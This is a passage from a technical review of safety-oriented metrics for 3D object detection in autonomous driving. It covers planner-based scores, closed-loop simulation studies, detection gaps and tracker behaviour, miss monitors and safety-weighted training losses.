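The third error is a missed stationary car in the lane ahead. Li and Yang tested such misses with two planners, one that brakes at up to 4 m/s² and needs about 30 m to stop, and one that brakes at up to 6 m/s² and needs about 20 m. If the stationary car is 25 m ahead, detecting it would let the harder-braking planner avoid a collision, but the gentler one would hit the car anyway. For the gentler planner, TIP rated a miss at 30 m as the worst, because detection there would only barely have prevented the collision. PKL rated closer misses as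 worse for both planners. This order also has some merit, because detecting the car at 25 m would have cut the gentler planner's impact speed from 14 m/s to roughly 6 m/s.

### Dependence on the planner

Li and Yang accept that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. Pham Cong and Ho (2026) found in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* that the same change in a detector's output can help one planner and harm another. Planner-specific scores are useful to a manufacturer because the danger of an error depends on the vehicle's planner. But the manufacturer has to recalculate the scores after changing the planner, and a public ranking based on one planner may not hold for other vehicles.

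A poor planner can also hide a detector's faults. If it ignores people on the pavement, failing to detect them doesn't affect the score, even if a better planner would have slowed down. PKL's planner isn't given the car's route, so at a junction it can't determine which objects are in the way. PKL also doesn't always rise as extreme errors get worse. When Guo and colleagues surrounded the car with ten non-existent cars 3 m away, PKL was 217, but with thirty it was 179. Li and Yang's solution is to validate the planner first. Theirs drove 111 miles between human interventions in city tests, which shows that it can handle ordinary traffic but is little evidence of how it would handle rare emergencies.

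A further objection, from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, is that PKL doesn't express an individual error in physical units. The paper's method does, and it needs no planner. In one example, the detector BEVFusion missed a vehicle in the lane ahead for about 16 seconds, and avoiding a collision would have required braking at up to 2.4 m/s². An engineer can compare that figure directly with the deceleration the brakes can produce.

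### Different plans and worse plans

A car can often pass a cone safely on either side. If a small position error makes the planner choose left instead of right, PKL may be high although nothing dangerous has happened. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead keep the current plan and estimate its risk in a more plausible version of the scene:

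relative risk = P(danger above the limit in the plausible scene, given that it is below the limit in the perceived scene)

One example of danger is a short time to collision. On 100 simulated perception failures, the method's F1 score for recognising the dangerous ones was twice that of the best alternative. The method is meant for use while driving, so it needs some sign of what the detector got wrong, such as a radar detection that the camera system discarded. If every sensor misses an object, the method lacks a more accurate scene for comparison.

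Pham Cong and Ho treated the labels in recorded data as the true scene and used them to score a braking planner for braking too little or too much. They ran the same detectors at low and high image resolution, with several datasets and planners. When the higher resolution changed a decision's score, the score got worse in 34–62% of cases, depending on the setup. In one nuScenes image, the higher resolution improved recall because the detector found a bus that it had missed at low resolution. But the system estimated the bus's position incorrectly from the single camera image and placed it in the car's path, so the planner braked hard unnecessarily.

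### Averaging over samples

PKL weights errors within a sample by their effect on the plan, but it then averages over all samples, so a rare disaster can have little effect on the score. The nuScenes test set has 6,008 samples, and one sample with a PKL of 200 would raise the mean by only 0.03. Guo and colleagues report the median to limit the influence of outliers, but the median would stay the same however bad the worst 3,000 samples became. The median is therefore suitable for comparing typical performance but not for assessing safety. TIP uses the worst alternative within a scene, but a score for the whole detector still has to combine scenes.

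Developers could report the worst samples separately, or the share of samples above some limit. They would still need to know how often such samples lead to harm. In the closed-loop tests in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, differences between plans predicted collisions less well than AP did.

### Models without an object list

End-to-end driving models may not output a list of objects, so researchers change the scene instead and measure how the driving changes. *What Do They See?* (2026) studies a vision-language-action model, which processes images and text and outputs a driving path. The researchers removed objects one at a time from the images of 210 scenes and measured how far the model's predicted paths shifted.

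Some of these models also explain their decisions in words. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a test that removes the object a model gives as its reason, then checks whether the explanation and the path both change. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) provides reference paths for altered scenes, because a model may correctly answer that it should slow down and still plan to drive on.

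Removing an object simulates a miss, so these tests can show which misses would affect the driving. They don't measure how often the model misses objects, and a safety target also requires that rate.

Removing one object at a time can also give the wrong answer. If two stopped cars block the road, removing either one leaves the plan unchanged, so both seem irrelevant. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) avoids this by adding each object alone to an empty road, where either car would make the vehicle stop. But this method also gives a high score to the second car in a queue, although missing it matters little as long as the detector finds the first.

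In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that places imaginary objects at different points around the car as it drives, to find where an unseen object would change the planner's action. It then runs a high-resolution detector on those parts of the image, and also rechecks the detections behind the current action. On three driving datasets, the system used about a quarter of the pixels and chose the same action in about 98% of frames as it would have with high-resolution detection of the whole image. Missing an object would not count as an error in this comparison if the high-resolution detector also missed it.

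## Simulation tests of which scores predict collisions

The planner-based scores measure changes in a plan, not crashes. To find out which offline scores correlate with fewer crashes, researchers can run the same simulated car with different detectors and compare each detector's scores with the number of collisions. This test is closed-loop because the car's actions, such as braking late, affect what it encounters next.

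### Sixteen detectors in one simulated car

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues report what they describe as the first comparison of this kind. They trained eight lidar detector designs and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, which gave 16 detectors. They used each detector to drive the same 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes are about 1.5 km long and run through dense traffic in six towns.

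The rest of the car stayed the same. A tracker passed an object on after following it for four frames in a row, and a neural planner called PlanT chose the path. The simulator supplied the lane and the state of the traffic lights, so all perception errors came from the detector and the tracker.

Schreier and colleagues then calculated how closely each offline score correlated with the number of collisions. They did the same for CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The table gives the correlations as absolute values. The 95% intervals are derived from figures in the paper, which does not report them.

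| Offline score | Correlation with collisions | 95% interval | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 | 0.87–0.98 | below 0.805 |
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.75–0.97 | 0.852 |
| AP | 0.903 | 0.74–0.97 | 0.805 |
| AP weighted by heading accuracy | 0.894 | 0.72–0.96 | 0.742 |
| Average displacement of the plan | 0.770 | 0.44–0.92 | 0.784 |
| Final displacement of the plan | 0.653 | 0.23–0.87 | 0.703 |

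The last two scores are planner-based. They measure the distance between the path planned from the detected objects and the path planned from the true objects, one as an average along the path and the other at its end point.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi conclude from their PKL results that average precision does not indicate how well a detector supports driving. The CARLA results contradict that, at least for detectors that differ as much as these 16, probably because a detector that misses fewer objects overall usually misses fewer nearby ones too. Two detectors could have the same average precision and very different risks, like the hypothetical detectors A and B, where B was 5,000 times as risky, but real detectors trained on the same data for the same task probably don't differ in this way.

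Weighting AP by distance strengthened its correlation with the collision count, as one would expect if many collisions involve a missed vehicle directly ahead. But it weakened the correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that distance weighting favours cars that drive defensively, which complete less of their routes.

The planner-based scores were the worst predictors of collisions, though average displacement came close to AP in predicting the driving score. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL or TIP, so these results are limited evidence against either. Displacement in metres also treats harmless and dangerous changes of path alike, and all the results depend on a single planner. Schreier and colleagues advise against relying on planner-based scores alone, which seems about right.

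The offline scores came from recordings of the same drives that produced the collisions. A developer normally has scores from a separate dataset, recorded in other places by another car, and those scores may predict collisions less well. Offline scores are attractive because they are fast to calculate. They took about four minutes per detector, while driving the 36 routes took three days on one graphics card.

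### How precise the correlations are

Sixteen detectors are a small sample. The usual way to get an interval for a correlation r from n cases is to transform it, add and subtract a margin, and transform the two ends back:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

margin = 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For NDS, r is 0.907, which gives a z of 1.51. With a margin of 0.54, z ranges from 0.97 to 2.05, which converts back to an interval for r of 0.75 to 0.97. The interval for average displacement, 0.44 to 0.92, overlaps most of this range.

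The formula assumes 16 unrelated detectors, but these are eight pairs whose members share a design and half their training. If each pair counted as a single case, the intervals would widen to 0.56–0.98 for NDS and 0.14–0.96 for average displacement. The correct intervals are probably somewhere between these and the ones calculated for 16 detectors.

Overlapping intervals don't show whether one score is better than another, because all the scores come from the same detectors and so tend to rise and fall together. A standard test (Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin's) also needs the correlation between the two scores, which the paper doesn't report. AP's lead over average displacement, 0.903 to 0.770, would be statistically significant if the two scores had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, but not if the correlation were 0.7. The difference between NDS and AP, 0.004, is far too small to be significant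 in either case.

### Emergency braking in a car park

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *USC*, tested whether their score predicts collisions. They used the Prescan simulator and a single scenario, in which a pedestrian crosses the path of a self-parking car and an emergency braking function has to stop the car. They ran the scenario 100 times with each of twelve camera detectors, which included two baselines and ten fine-tuned versions of one model, PGD.

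The collision rate correlated at 0.699 with mAP, 0.806 with NDS, 0.814 with mAUSC (the average USC over all classes) and 0.925 with NDS-USC, again ignoring signs. With 12 detectors, the 95% intervals are 0.21–0.91 for mAP and 0.75–0.98 for NDS-USC. The real uncertainty is larger because ten of the detectors are relatives of one model and provide less information than ten unrelated detectors would.

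The correlation for mAP is much lower here than the 0.903 in CARLA. This could be due to chance, since the intervals overlap widely, but the choice of detectors probably matters too. Versions of a single model are likely to have similar mAPs, and a narrower spread of scores lowers the correlation. For example, if the trend and the scatter of collisions around it were the same as in CARLA, but the detectors' APs were spread only 46% as widely, the correlation would fall from 0.903 to 0.70.

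The scenario also favours USC. Whether the car stops in time depends on one nearby pedestrian, and the car brakes late if the detector places the pedestrian's box too far away, which is the error USC penalises. Liao and colleagues also use USC in a training loss, so the fine-tuned versions probably differ more in where they place their boxes than in how many objects they find. On a city route, with misses, false alarms and traffic from several directions, NDS-USC might lose much of its lead. These two studies don't show whether NDS-USC would beat distance-weighted AP, because neither tested both scores.

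### Better plans without a collision count

Closed-loop tests take a lot of resources, and much of the evidence for safety-weighted scores still comes from recordings. *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance* extends Ceccarelli and Montecchi's work on criticality to six detectors, again on ten nuScenes sequences with PKL as the measure. It makes the confidence threshold depend on criticality. For example, with a base threshold of 0.65 and a correction factor of 1.3, an object with low criticality needs confidence above 0.845, while a highly critical one needs only 0.5.

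This rule improved the mean PKL of all six detectors. The mean fell sharply for three of them (from 78.3 to 40.1 for PointPillars, for example) and by 3–7% for the other three, whose plans were already good. A simpler rule, which discarded every object of low criticality, made the worst sample worse for some detectors, apparently because it occasionally removed too much.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new rule because Ceccarelli and Montecchi searched many combinations of settings and reported the best PKL on the same ten sequences, which gives a rule with more settings more chances to fit them. The improvement is also measured in PKL, which, as they say, doesn't show whether a departure from the reference path is dangerous or safe. In the earlier paper, they propose checking whether the planned path overlaps the true position of any vehicle during the next four seconds. That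 would be closer to a collision count, although the other drivers in a recording can't react.

In the baseline results, the detectors REG and SSN had mAPs of 0.45 and 0.46, but mean PKLs of 78.95 and 3.49. For cars alone, their APs were 0.81 and 0.83 and their PKLs 76.00 and 2.30. REG therefore located cars nearly as well as SSN. Because nuScenes matches boxes by their centres, AP does not penalise errors in heading, size or speed, and such errors may explain REG's much worse PKL. If so, AP fails to separate two detectors that would make a car drive very differently. But neither detector was tested in driving, so the gap in PKL could also come from a weakness in PKL's planner.

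Safety-oriented scores don't agree well with each other either. Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compared PKL with an F1 score weighted by criticality. Over 894 nuScenes samples, the correlation was 0.21. It rose to 0.58 when they deleted detections near the car and kept only scenes with at most four cars. In one sample, where the car turns right at an intersection, PointPillars reported two non-existent objects just ahead. It did much worse than SSN on the criticality-weighted score (0.69 against 0.96) but much better on PKL (0.68 against 3.67, where lower is better).

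The two scores have a correlation of only 0.21, so they can't both be good measures of the same danger. If each had a correlation of r with the true danger of a sample, their correlation with each other would be at least 2r² − 1, so r can't be above 0.78 for both. Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using the scores together because they capture different things. That is reasonable for finding faults, but it doesn't show which score to trust when they disagree about a detector.

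### Recent closed-loop tests

Collision counts do little to distinguish between systems that are all fairly good. *CARE* (2026), a study of how to direct a lidar sensor with a limited measurement budget, reports no collisions in 245 simulated episodes in CARLA, but the methods it compares differed in how early they detected hazards and how often they braked. When a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle and the lidar had 10% of its full budget, methods that used a camera to guide the lidar detected the pedestrian at about 15 m and braked in every episode. A method that relied on the history of the scene detected the pedestrian at 11.9 m and braked in three out of five episodes. Engineers can use detection distance, braking and closest approach to compare systems when there are no collisions, but they still have to work out how often a near miss would become a collision.

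Pham Cong and colleagues also measured braking, in 465 CARLA runs per system (155 routes with three versions of the traffic). All the systems used the same detector but differed in where in the image they ran it. A separate controller steered without data on other road users, so the car could respond to them only by braking. They counted missed braking, needless hard braking and runs with a preventable collision. Schreier and colleagues counted every collision involving the car. Counting only preventable collisions is an improvement, because a better detector can't always stop another vehicle from hitting the car. Pham Cong and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of braking behaviour, not driving safety.

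The link between offline and closed-loop results seems weaker for models that drive directly from images. Codevilla, Lopez and colleagues reported in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) that two models with the same prediction error can drive very differently. Recent models have the same problem. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang trained two end-to-end planners on artificial dangerous scenes and then tested them in a photorealistic simulator. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. UniAD improved substantially on recorded data but only modestly in the simulator. These scores are for planned paths, so the results don't apply directly to mAP, but they are a reason to distrust any offline gain that nobody has tested in closed loop.

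### From a ranking to a collision rate

A high correlation across 16 detectors means that vehicles with weak detectors generally crash more than those with strong ones, but a developer usually has to choose among a few strong detectors. If AP and collisions follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.903 implies that AP ranks two randomly chosen detectors correctly 86% of the time. Among detectors whose APs are spread only a third as widely, with the same scatter in collisions at a given AP, the correlation would be 0.57 and AP would rank pairs correctly only 69% of the time. Guo and colleagues saw a similar drop among the better detectors when they compared mAP with PKL.

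The simulation itself may not be enough to choose between two detectors. If one had 20 collisions on the 36 routes and the other had 28, chance could easily explain the difference. Testing more routes would help, but each set of 36 takes three days of computing.

Correlation also doesn't measure how often a car crashes. If every detector in the CARLA study had crashed a thousand times less often, all the correlations would be the same. The 36 routes add up to about 54 km, so by the rule of three, even a detector with no collisions could still crash as often as once per 18 km in this kind of traffic. In the car park, a detector with no collisions in 100 runs could still have a collision rate of 3%. Oboril and colleagues' target was one severe collision per million hours.

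Liao and colleagues do try to get from a correlation to a number of collisions in their 2026 paper. They consider an intersection with 5.48 collisions a year and ask how many fewer there would be if roadside sensors raised the vehicles' detection score by 7.5 points:

change in collisions = correlation × (standard deviation of collisions / standard deviation of scores) × change in score

They assume a correlation of −0.8, based on the car-park test, and a standard deviation of 5 points for the scores. For yearly collisions they use a standard deviation of 2.34, the square root of 5.48, which assumes the count varies purely at random. They calculate 2.81 fewer collisions a year.

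The formula needs the standard deviation of collisions between better and worse detectors. The estimate instead uses random year-to-year variation, which would exist even if the detector never changed. This makes the prediction depend on the counting period. Counting over two years changes the predicted reduction from 2.81 collisions a year to about 2.0. At an intersection with one collision a year, the method predicts a reduction of 1.2, which would leave an impossible −0.2 collisions a year. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions, including the straight-line relationship, and call for closed-loop simulation and long-term field studies to replace it.

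## Brief and lasting detection errors

Most detection scores treat every frame as a separate test, although a short gap in detection is much less dangerous than a long one. Oboril and colleagues give the example of a detector that misses an object in 500 of 1,000 consecutive frames. The misses could be 100 gaps of five frames each, or one gap of 500 frames. Their collision model counts frames, so the error rate is 0.5 in both cases. They plan to add duration to the model.

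At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, a car travels 7 m during a five-frame detection gap and 694 m during a 500-frame gap. One hundred of the short gaps add up to the same distance as the long one, but the car can often still brake in time after 7 m, while over 694 m it would hit almost anything standing in its lane. The duration of a gap and the distance it covers also depend on the frame rate. At five frames per second, the rate of the recordings that Oboril and colleagues tested, a five-frame gap lasts one second and covers 14 m.

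### How a tracker changes errors

The planner receives the tracker's output, so the tracker's settings affect which detection errors matter. A simple tracker has two settings. One is the number of consecutive detections required before it reports a new object, and the other is the number of consecutive misses allowed before it drops an existing one. Suppose these are four and nine, at ten frames per second. If the detector misses a tracked object for five frames, the tracker predicts where the object has moved and keeps reporting it, so the planner's input hardly changes.

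A tracker's prediction during a gap in detections can be wrong because many trackers assume constant speed. If the car ahead starts braking at 6 m/s² just as the gap begins, after 0.8 seconds it is 4.8 m/s slower and 1.9 m closer than the tracker predicts.

The tracker also delays reporting new objects. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the tracker reports them to the planner 0.3 seconds after the first detection, or later if the detector misses them in one of the next three frames. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 4 m in 0.3 seconds.

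The tracker keeps false alarms of up to three frames from reaching the planner, but it prolongs any that last longer. If the detector reports a non-existent car in four frames, the tracker passes it on in the fourth and drops it only after nine frames without a detection. The planner therefore receives this phantom for 0.9 seconds, close to the one second that Oboril and colleagues consider necessary for a false alarm to have noticeable consequences on a motorway. A tracker that dropped objects sooner would shorten phantoms but lose real objects more easily.

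Even a short gap in detection can be dangerous if the system doesn't remember objects for long enough. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulations in which the vehicle ahead on a motorway disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision.

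### Fourteen misses before a stopped car

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) builds a safety case for a camera detector using the stopped-car example from Salay and colleagues. In that example, the tracker drops the car after nine missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. The figure of five frames, or 0.48 seconds, comes from how the vehicle moves after the track is lost.

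The approaching vehicle starts at 40 km/h and brakes gently. With 19.65 m left, it has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. If the tracker loses the stopped car at this point, the vehicle accelerates at up to 3 m/s². After 0.48 seconds it is moving at 9.4 m/s with 15.5 m left, and at its maximum braking rate of 2.86 m/s² it needs almost exactly that distance to stop. The longest interruption the vehicle can tolerate depends heavily on its brakes. By the same calculation, a vehicle that could brake at 6 m/s² would tolerate about 0.8 seconds.

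A lower miss rate can therefore be more dangerous than a higher one. An approach lasts up to 55 frames. If the detector misses the car in two separate groups of nine frames (33% of the frames), the tracker bridges both gaps and the vehicle stops safely. But the vehicle crashes if the detector misses 14 frames in a row (25%) at the worst moment. If the tracker needed four detections before reporting the car again, 11 misses in a row would be enough to cause a crash.

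Salvi and colleagues do not use these lengths in their final calculation. They tested the detector on individual images, which don't show how long a miss lasts, and they conservatively count every miss of the stopped car as a crash. With a miss rate of up to 23% and a stopped car every 500 m, they get 5.1 crashes per 10,000 frames, or about 18 an hour. This figure is too pessimistic to be much use for judging the detector.

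### The same miss rate with longer gaps

A two-state Markov chain is a simple way to include duration. In each frame the object is either detected or missed, and the chance of switching depends only on the current state. Two numbers describe the chain: the average length of a gap and the average length of the periods between gaps. They determine the miss rate:

miss rate = average gap / (average gap + average period between gaps)

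Doubling both lengths leaves the miss rate unchanged but makes long gaps far more likely. The table applies this to the stopped car, using the 5.2% miss rate that Salay and colleagues measured in ordinary scenes and an approach of 55 frames:

| Average gap | Chance of 14 or more misses in a row during one approach |
|---|---|
| 1.05 frames (independent misses) | Practically zero |
| 2 frames | 1 in 7,300 |
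| 5 frames | 1 in 38 |
| 10 frames | 1 in 15 |

Salay and colleagues assume that misses are independent but also count scattered misses in their limit of one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. These simplifications roughly cancel out if gaps last two frames on average, but the limit is far too optimistic if they typically last five. As with the correlated images of airport signs, the miss rate alone isn't enough, and engineers have to measure the gaps in continuous recordings.

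Piazzoni and colleagues tested how detection gaps affect Apollo, an open-source driving system. They bypassed its perception and gave it the simulator's true objects, with misses added by a two-state Markov chain. The car had to follow another vehicle along a straight road to a red light, with detection gaps averaging up to 10 seconds. They ran each experiment at least 30 times because the misses were random.

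Collisions became less frequent as Apollo received a detection of the vehicle in more frames, up to about 75% of frames. Beyond that, more detections made no visible difference. The length of the longest gap between detections mattered much more. Even when Apollo rarely received a detection, it could avoid a collision as long as the gaps were short. The 75% figure comes from one scenario and one version of Apollo, so it is not a safe level for detectors in general. Each experiment had 30 runs, so even if none ended in a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as 10%.

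Piazzoni and colleagues also showed that a car can fail to brake for a pedestrian even when recall is 100%. In an experiment modelled on the fatal Tempe crash of 2018, a pedestrian crossed the road and Apollo received the correct position in every frame, but with some probability the system lost the track and treated the pedestrian as a new object. When this probability approached 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it didn't predict that their paths would cross and didn't brake. Apollo had handled frequent interruptions better when following a vehicle, because that vehicle was already in the car's path and Apollo didn't need to predict its movement to identify it as an obstacle.

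Piazzoni and colleagues chose the gap lengths by hand. *PEM* (2023) instead describes how to learn such a model from recorded data, with separate switching probabilities for different conditions, such as how much of an object is visible. This makes the simulated gaps more realistic, provided the recordings contain enough long gaps.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) directly compares brief and lasting errors. It reports 18,356 simulated runs of a car crossing an intersection, about half of them with added perception errors such as misses, phantoms and shifted positions. For brief errors, the software determined at random every 14.5 milliseconds whether the error was active. For lasting errors, it did this once at the start and kept the result until the end of the run. Both used the same probabilities, from 1% to 50%, so errors were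 active for the same share of the time on average.

Brief errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.34 and lasting ones by 3.86, even though roughly four out of five runs in the lasting-error group contained no added error. The results pool six kinds of error and come from a single intersection with a simplified controller, so the ratio between the two figures may not hold elsewhere.

### Tracking scores and delay

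Researchers usually evaluate trackers with multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) or higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA). MOTA adds up three kinds of error over all frames:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches) / true objects

An identity switch occurs when the tracker gives a different number to an object it was already following. HOTA combines two values and averages the result over several matching thresholds:

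HOTA = √(detection accuracy × association accuracy)

Detection accuracy is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, misses and false alarms. Association accuracy measures how consistently one track follows one object. The table applies both scores to the 1,000 frames from Oboril and colleagues' example, assuming a single object and exact boxes:

| What the tracker reports | MOTA | HOTA |
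|---|---|---|
| Nothing for 500 frames, then one unbroken track | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 five-frame gaps, filled with predicted positions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 five-frame gaps, left empty, same track throughout | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 five-frame gaps, new track after each | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Both scores rise when a tracker bridges gaps and fall when it breaks tracks, so they would have revealed the problem with Apollo's pedestrian. But a 50-second gap and 100 half-second gaps get the same score if the tracker leaves the gaps empty and keeps the same track. If it starts a new track after each gap, the single long gap even scores higher.

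Delay scores measure time directly. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) uses a simple definition for a system that recognises road works:

delay = time of the system's report − true time

A positive value means the system was late. In the tests, the warning was off by 2.7 seconds on average, but a few very large errors raised that average, and the median was 1.3 seconds. Both figures are based on absolute errors, so a warning 2 seconds early counts the same as one 2 seconds late. A safety assessment needs a separate count of late warnings.

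The tolerable delay depends on the situation. In Nascimento and colleagues' intersection, delaying all perception by 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, while a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one. A score that compares each frame's output with the objects in that same frame would show either delay only as small position errors.

### Braking effort over a whole error

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* uses one score for phantoms and another for misses. Both start from the braking that an object ahead seems to require:

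required braking = (closing speed)² / [2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time)]

The reaction time is 0.3 seconds. For misses, the calculation also includes the other vehicle's acceleration, and it caps the result at 10 m/s². The scores are then:

False Speed Reduction (FSR) = duration of the phantom × average required braking

Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) = highest required braking in any frame of the miss

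In one nuScenes scene, a phantom that lasted 12 seconds and required braking of 1.46 m/s² had an FSR of 17.5 m/s. Another required 6.4 m/s² but lasted only 1.5 seconds, so its FSR was 9.5 m/s. FSR therefore ranks the longer phantom as worse. That is reasonable for measuring disruption, but the harder braking for the shorter one would be more likely to cause a rear-end collision.

A comparison of two tracking systems on nuScenes cars shows the advantage of measuring unneeded braking over counting errors. AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom tracks than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms added up to much more unneeded braking (60,242 against 39,955 m/s) because they tended to last longer. BEVFusion had only 3,440 phantom tracks and a total of 4,723 m/s. On Argoverse 2, the order of the first two was reversed, with totals of 5,315 m/s for AB3DMOT and 12,025 m/s for CenterPoint.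 All three systems used the same low confidence threshold of 0.1, which affects each of them differently.

The totals overstate how much speed a car would lose. The highest FSR for a single phantom was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, because the recorded car never reacts to the phantom and the required braking keeps adding up. The average braking also excludes frames that require none, but the duration includes them. A phantom that requires braking at 4 m/s² in one of ten frames, at two frames per second, therefore has an FSR of 20 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

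MDR does not include duration, although a lasting miss normally leads to a higher peak in required braking. If a car drives at 14 m/s towards a stationary vehicle it hasn't detected, the required braking rises from 2.1 m/s² at 50 m to 6.2 m/s² at 20 m. This rise may not appear in recorded data. BEVFusion missed the vehicle ahead for 16 seconds in one recording, but the MDR was only 2.4 m/s², below the critical threshold of 4 m/s², because the recorded car wasn't relying on BEVFusion and slowed down normally. A car that did rely on it might have crashed.

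Most misses counted as critical are probably harmless. About 90% of the critical car misses on nuScenes were off the vehicle's path, typically by more than 20 m. They passed the filter because it checks only whether two vehicles could physically meet within five seconds, and ignores lanes and road boundaries. This supports the paper's advice to use the scores to find cases that deserve a closer look, not to certify safety.

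### Detecting misses while driving

A system has no true labels on the road, so it can't count its own misses. It can, however, check whether its detections are consistent over time. *PerceMon* (2021) describes a monitor for rules such as one requiring that any object detected with high confidence, and not near the edge of the image, was also detected in the previous frame with sufficient confidence. Flickering detections break this rule, but so does a correctly detected pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. The rule also can't reveal an object that the detector never finds.

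In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) instead look for signs of a miss inside the detector, CenterPoint. Their monitor summarises each channel of CenterPoint's internal activity with five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. A small network uses the summaries from the last four frames, which cover 1.5 seconds, to estimate whether CenterPoint is currently missing any road user in a corridor up to 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side.

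Using four frames instead of one raised the AUC from 0.686 to 0.704, where 0.5 is chance. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor also raised false alarms in 75.9% of the frames without a miss, down from 81.8% with a single frame. On the 6,019 test frames, it would raise about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones, so a car that slowed down at every alarm would do so in almost four out of five frames. Using several frames gives a consistent but small improvement, and Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as one signal among several.

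The monitor predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as it detected current ones. This may be partly because a miss that has already begun often continues. Yatbaz and colleagues score each frame separately and do not identify the missed object, so their results don't show how many lasting misses the monitor would catch in time. For the stopped car, an alarm would be useful in the first nine frames but too late in the fourteenth.

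### What a track-level requirement should specify

A requirement for whole tracks has to cover more than a miss rate:

- which objects it applies to, such as vehicles and pedestrians in the car's path or able to enter it
- the latest distance or time at which the planner must first receive the object
- the longest permitted gap in what the planner receives, for each range of speeds
- how accurate the object's speed must be, including after a gap
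- how long a phantom may last if it causes braking above a given rate
- how often the system may exceed each limit, per hour or per approach

Engineers should state limits on missed detections in seconds rather than frames. If they doubled the frame rate to 20 per second and left the tracker's limit at nine misses, the tracker would drop objects after 0.45 seconds instead of 0.9. They should also state separate limits for the detector and the tracker, so that they can replace one without retesting everything.

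For the stopped car, the longest permitted gap in the tracker's output would be a little under 0.48 seconds. At 80 approaches an hour, a target of one collision per million hours would allow a longer gap in only one of 80 million approaches, even if this situation used the whole error budget. Testing that directly is impractical. Engineers could count shorter gaps, which are more common, and extrapolate to longer ones, but this works only if both have the same causes. If the detector misses a car for the whole approach, that approach has no short gaps to count.

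## Training detectors with safety-weighted losses

Better metrics help developers choose between detectors, but they don't change what a detector learns. During training, a network adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss, and the usual losses penalise an error on a distant parked car about as much as one on a pedestrian in the vehicle's path. Several researchers have therefore designed losses that penalise dangerous errors more heavily. Their detectors make somewhat fewer of these errors, but there is little evidence yet that a vehicle using them would crash less.

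### From costs to a loss

Suppose a detector has to decide whether there is a pedestrian at a certain spot, and a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm. A cost matrix sets this out:

| | Pedestrian there | Nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a pedestrian | 0 | 1 |
| Detector reports nothing | 25 | 0 |

During training, the network outputs a probability p that a pedestrian is there. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is −ln(p) if there is one and −ln(1 − p) if there isn't. Cost-sensitive learning multiplies each part by the cost of the corresponding error:

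loss with a pedestrian = −25 × ln(p)

loss without a pedestrian = −1 × ln(1 − p)

The weights matter where the network can't be right every time. Suppose a pedestrian is present at 10% of the spots that look alike to the network. Ordinary training moves its output for those spots towards 0.10. Weighted training moves it towards:

p = (25 × 0.1) / (25 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 0.74

With a threshold of 0.5, the second network reports a pedestrian at all of these spots and the first at none.

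### Rarity, difficulty and danger

Most weighted losses use weights that are unrelated to harm. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) describes the classical scheme, which makes each class's weight inversely proportional to its share of the training data. With enough data, this optimises balanced accuracy, in which every class counts equally. In the 18-class version of nuScenes, the rarest class would get 1,670 times the weight of the most common one. Debris would get far more weight than adult pedestrians only because it has fewer labels.

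Focal loss weights examples by difficulty. For a real object to which the network gives probability p, it is:

focal loss = −α × (1 − p)^γ × ln(p)

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy loss by α(1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the detector assigns to the correct class, α is a constant, and γ is usually 2. When p is 0.9, (1 − p)^γ is 0.01, so easy examples add little to the total loss. This can work against safety, because distant pedestrians are often the hardest to detect and the least urgent.

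*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* accounts for danger by changing the focal loss exponent from γ to γ − κ, where κ is the pedestrian's criticality, between 0 and 1. Two thirds of the weight in κ goes to how soon the pedestrian and the car could collide in the worst case, and one third to the distance between them. These values come from the training labels, so the detector doesn't need them after training.

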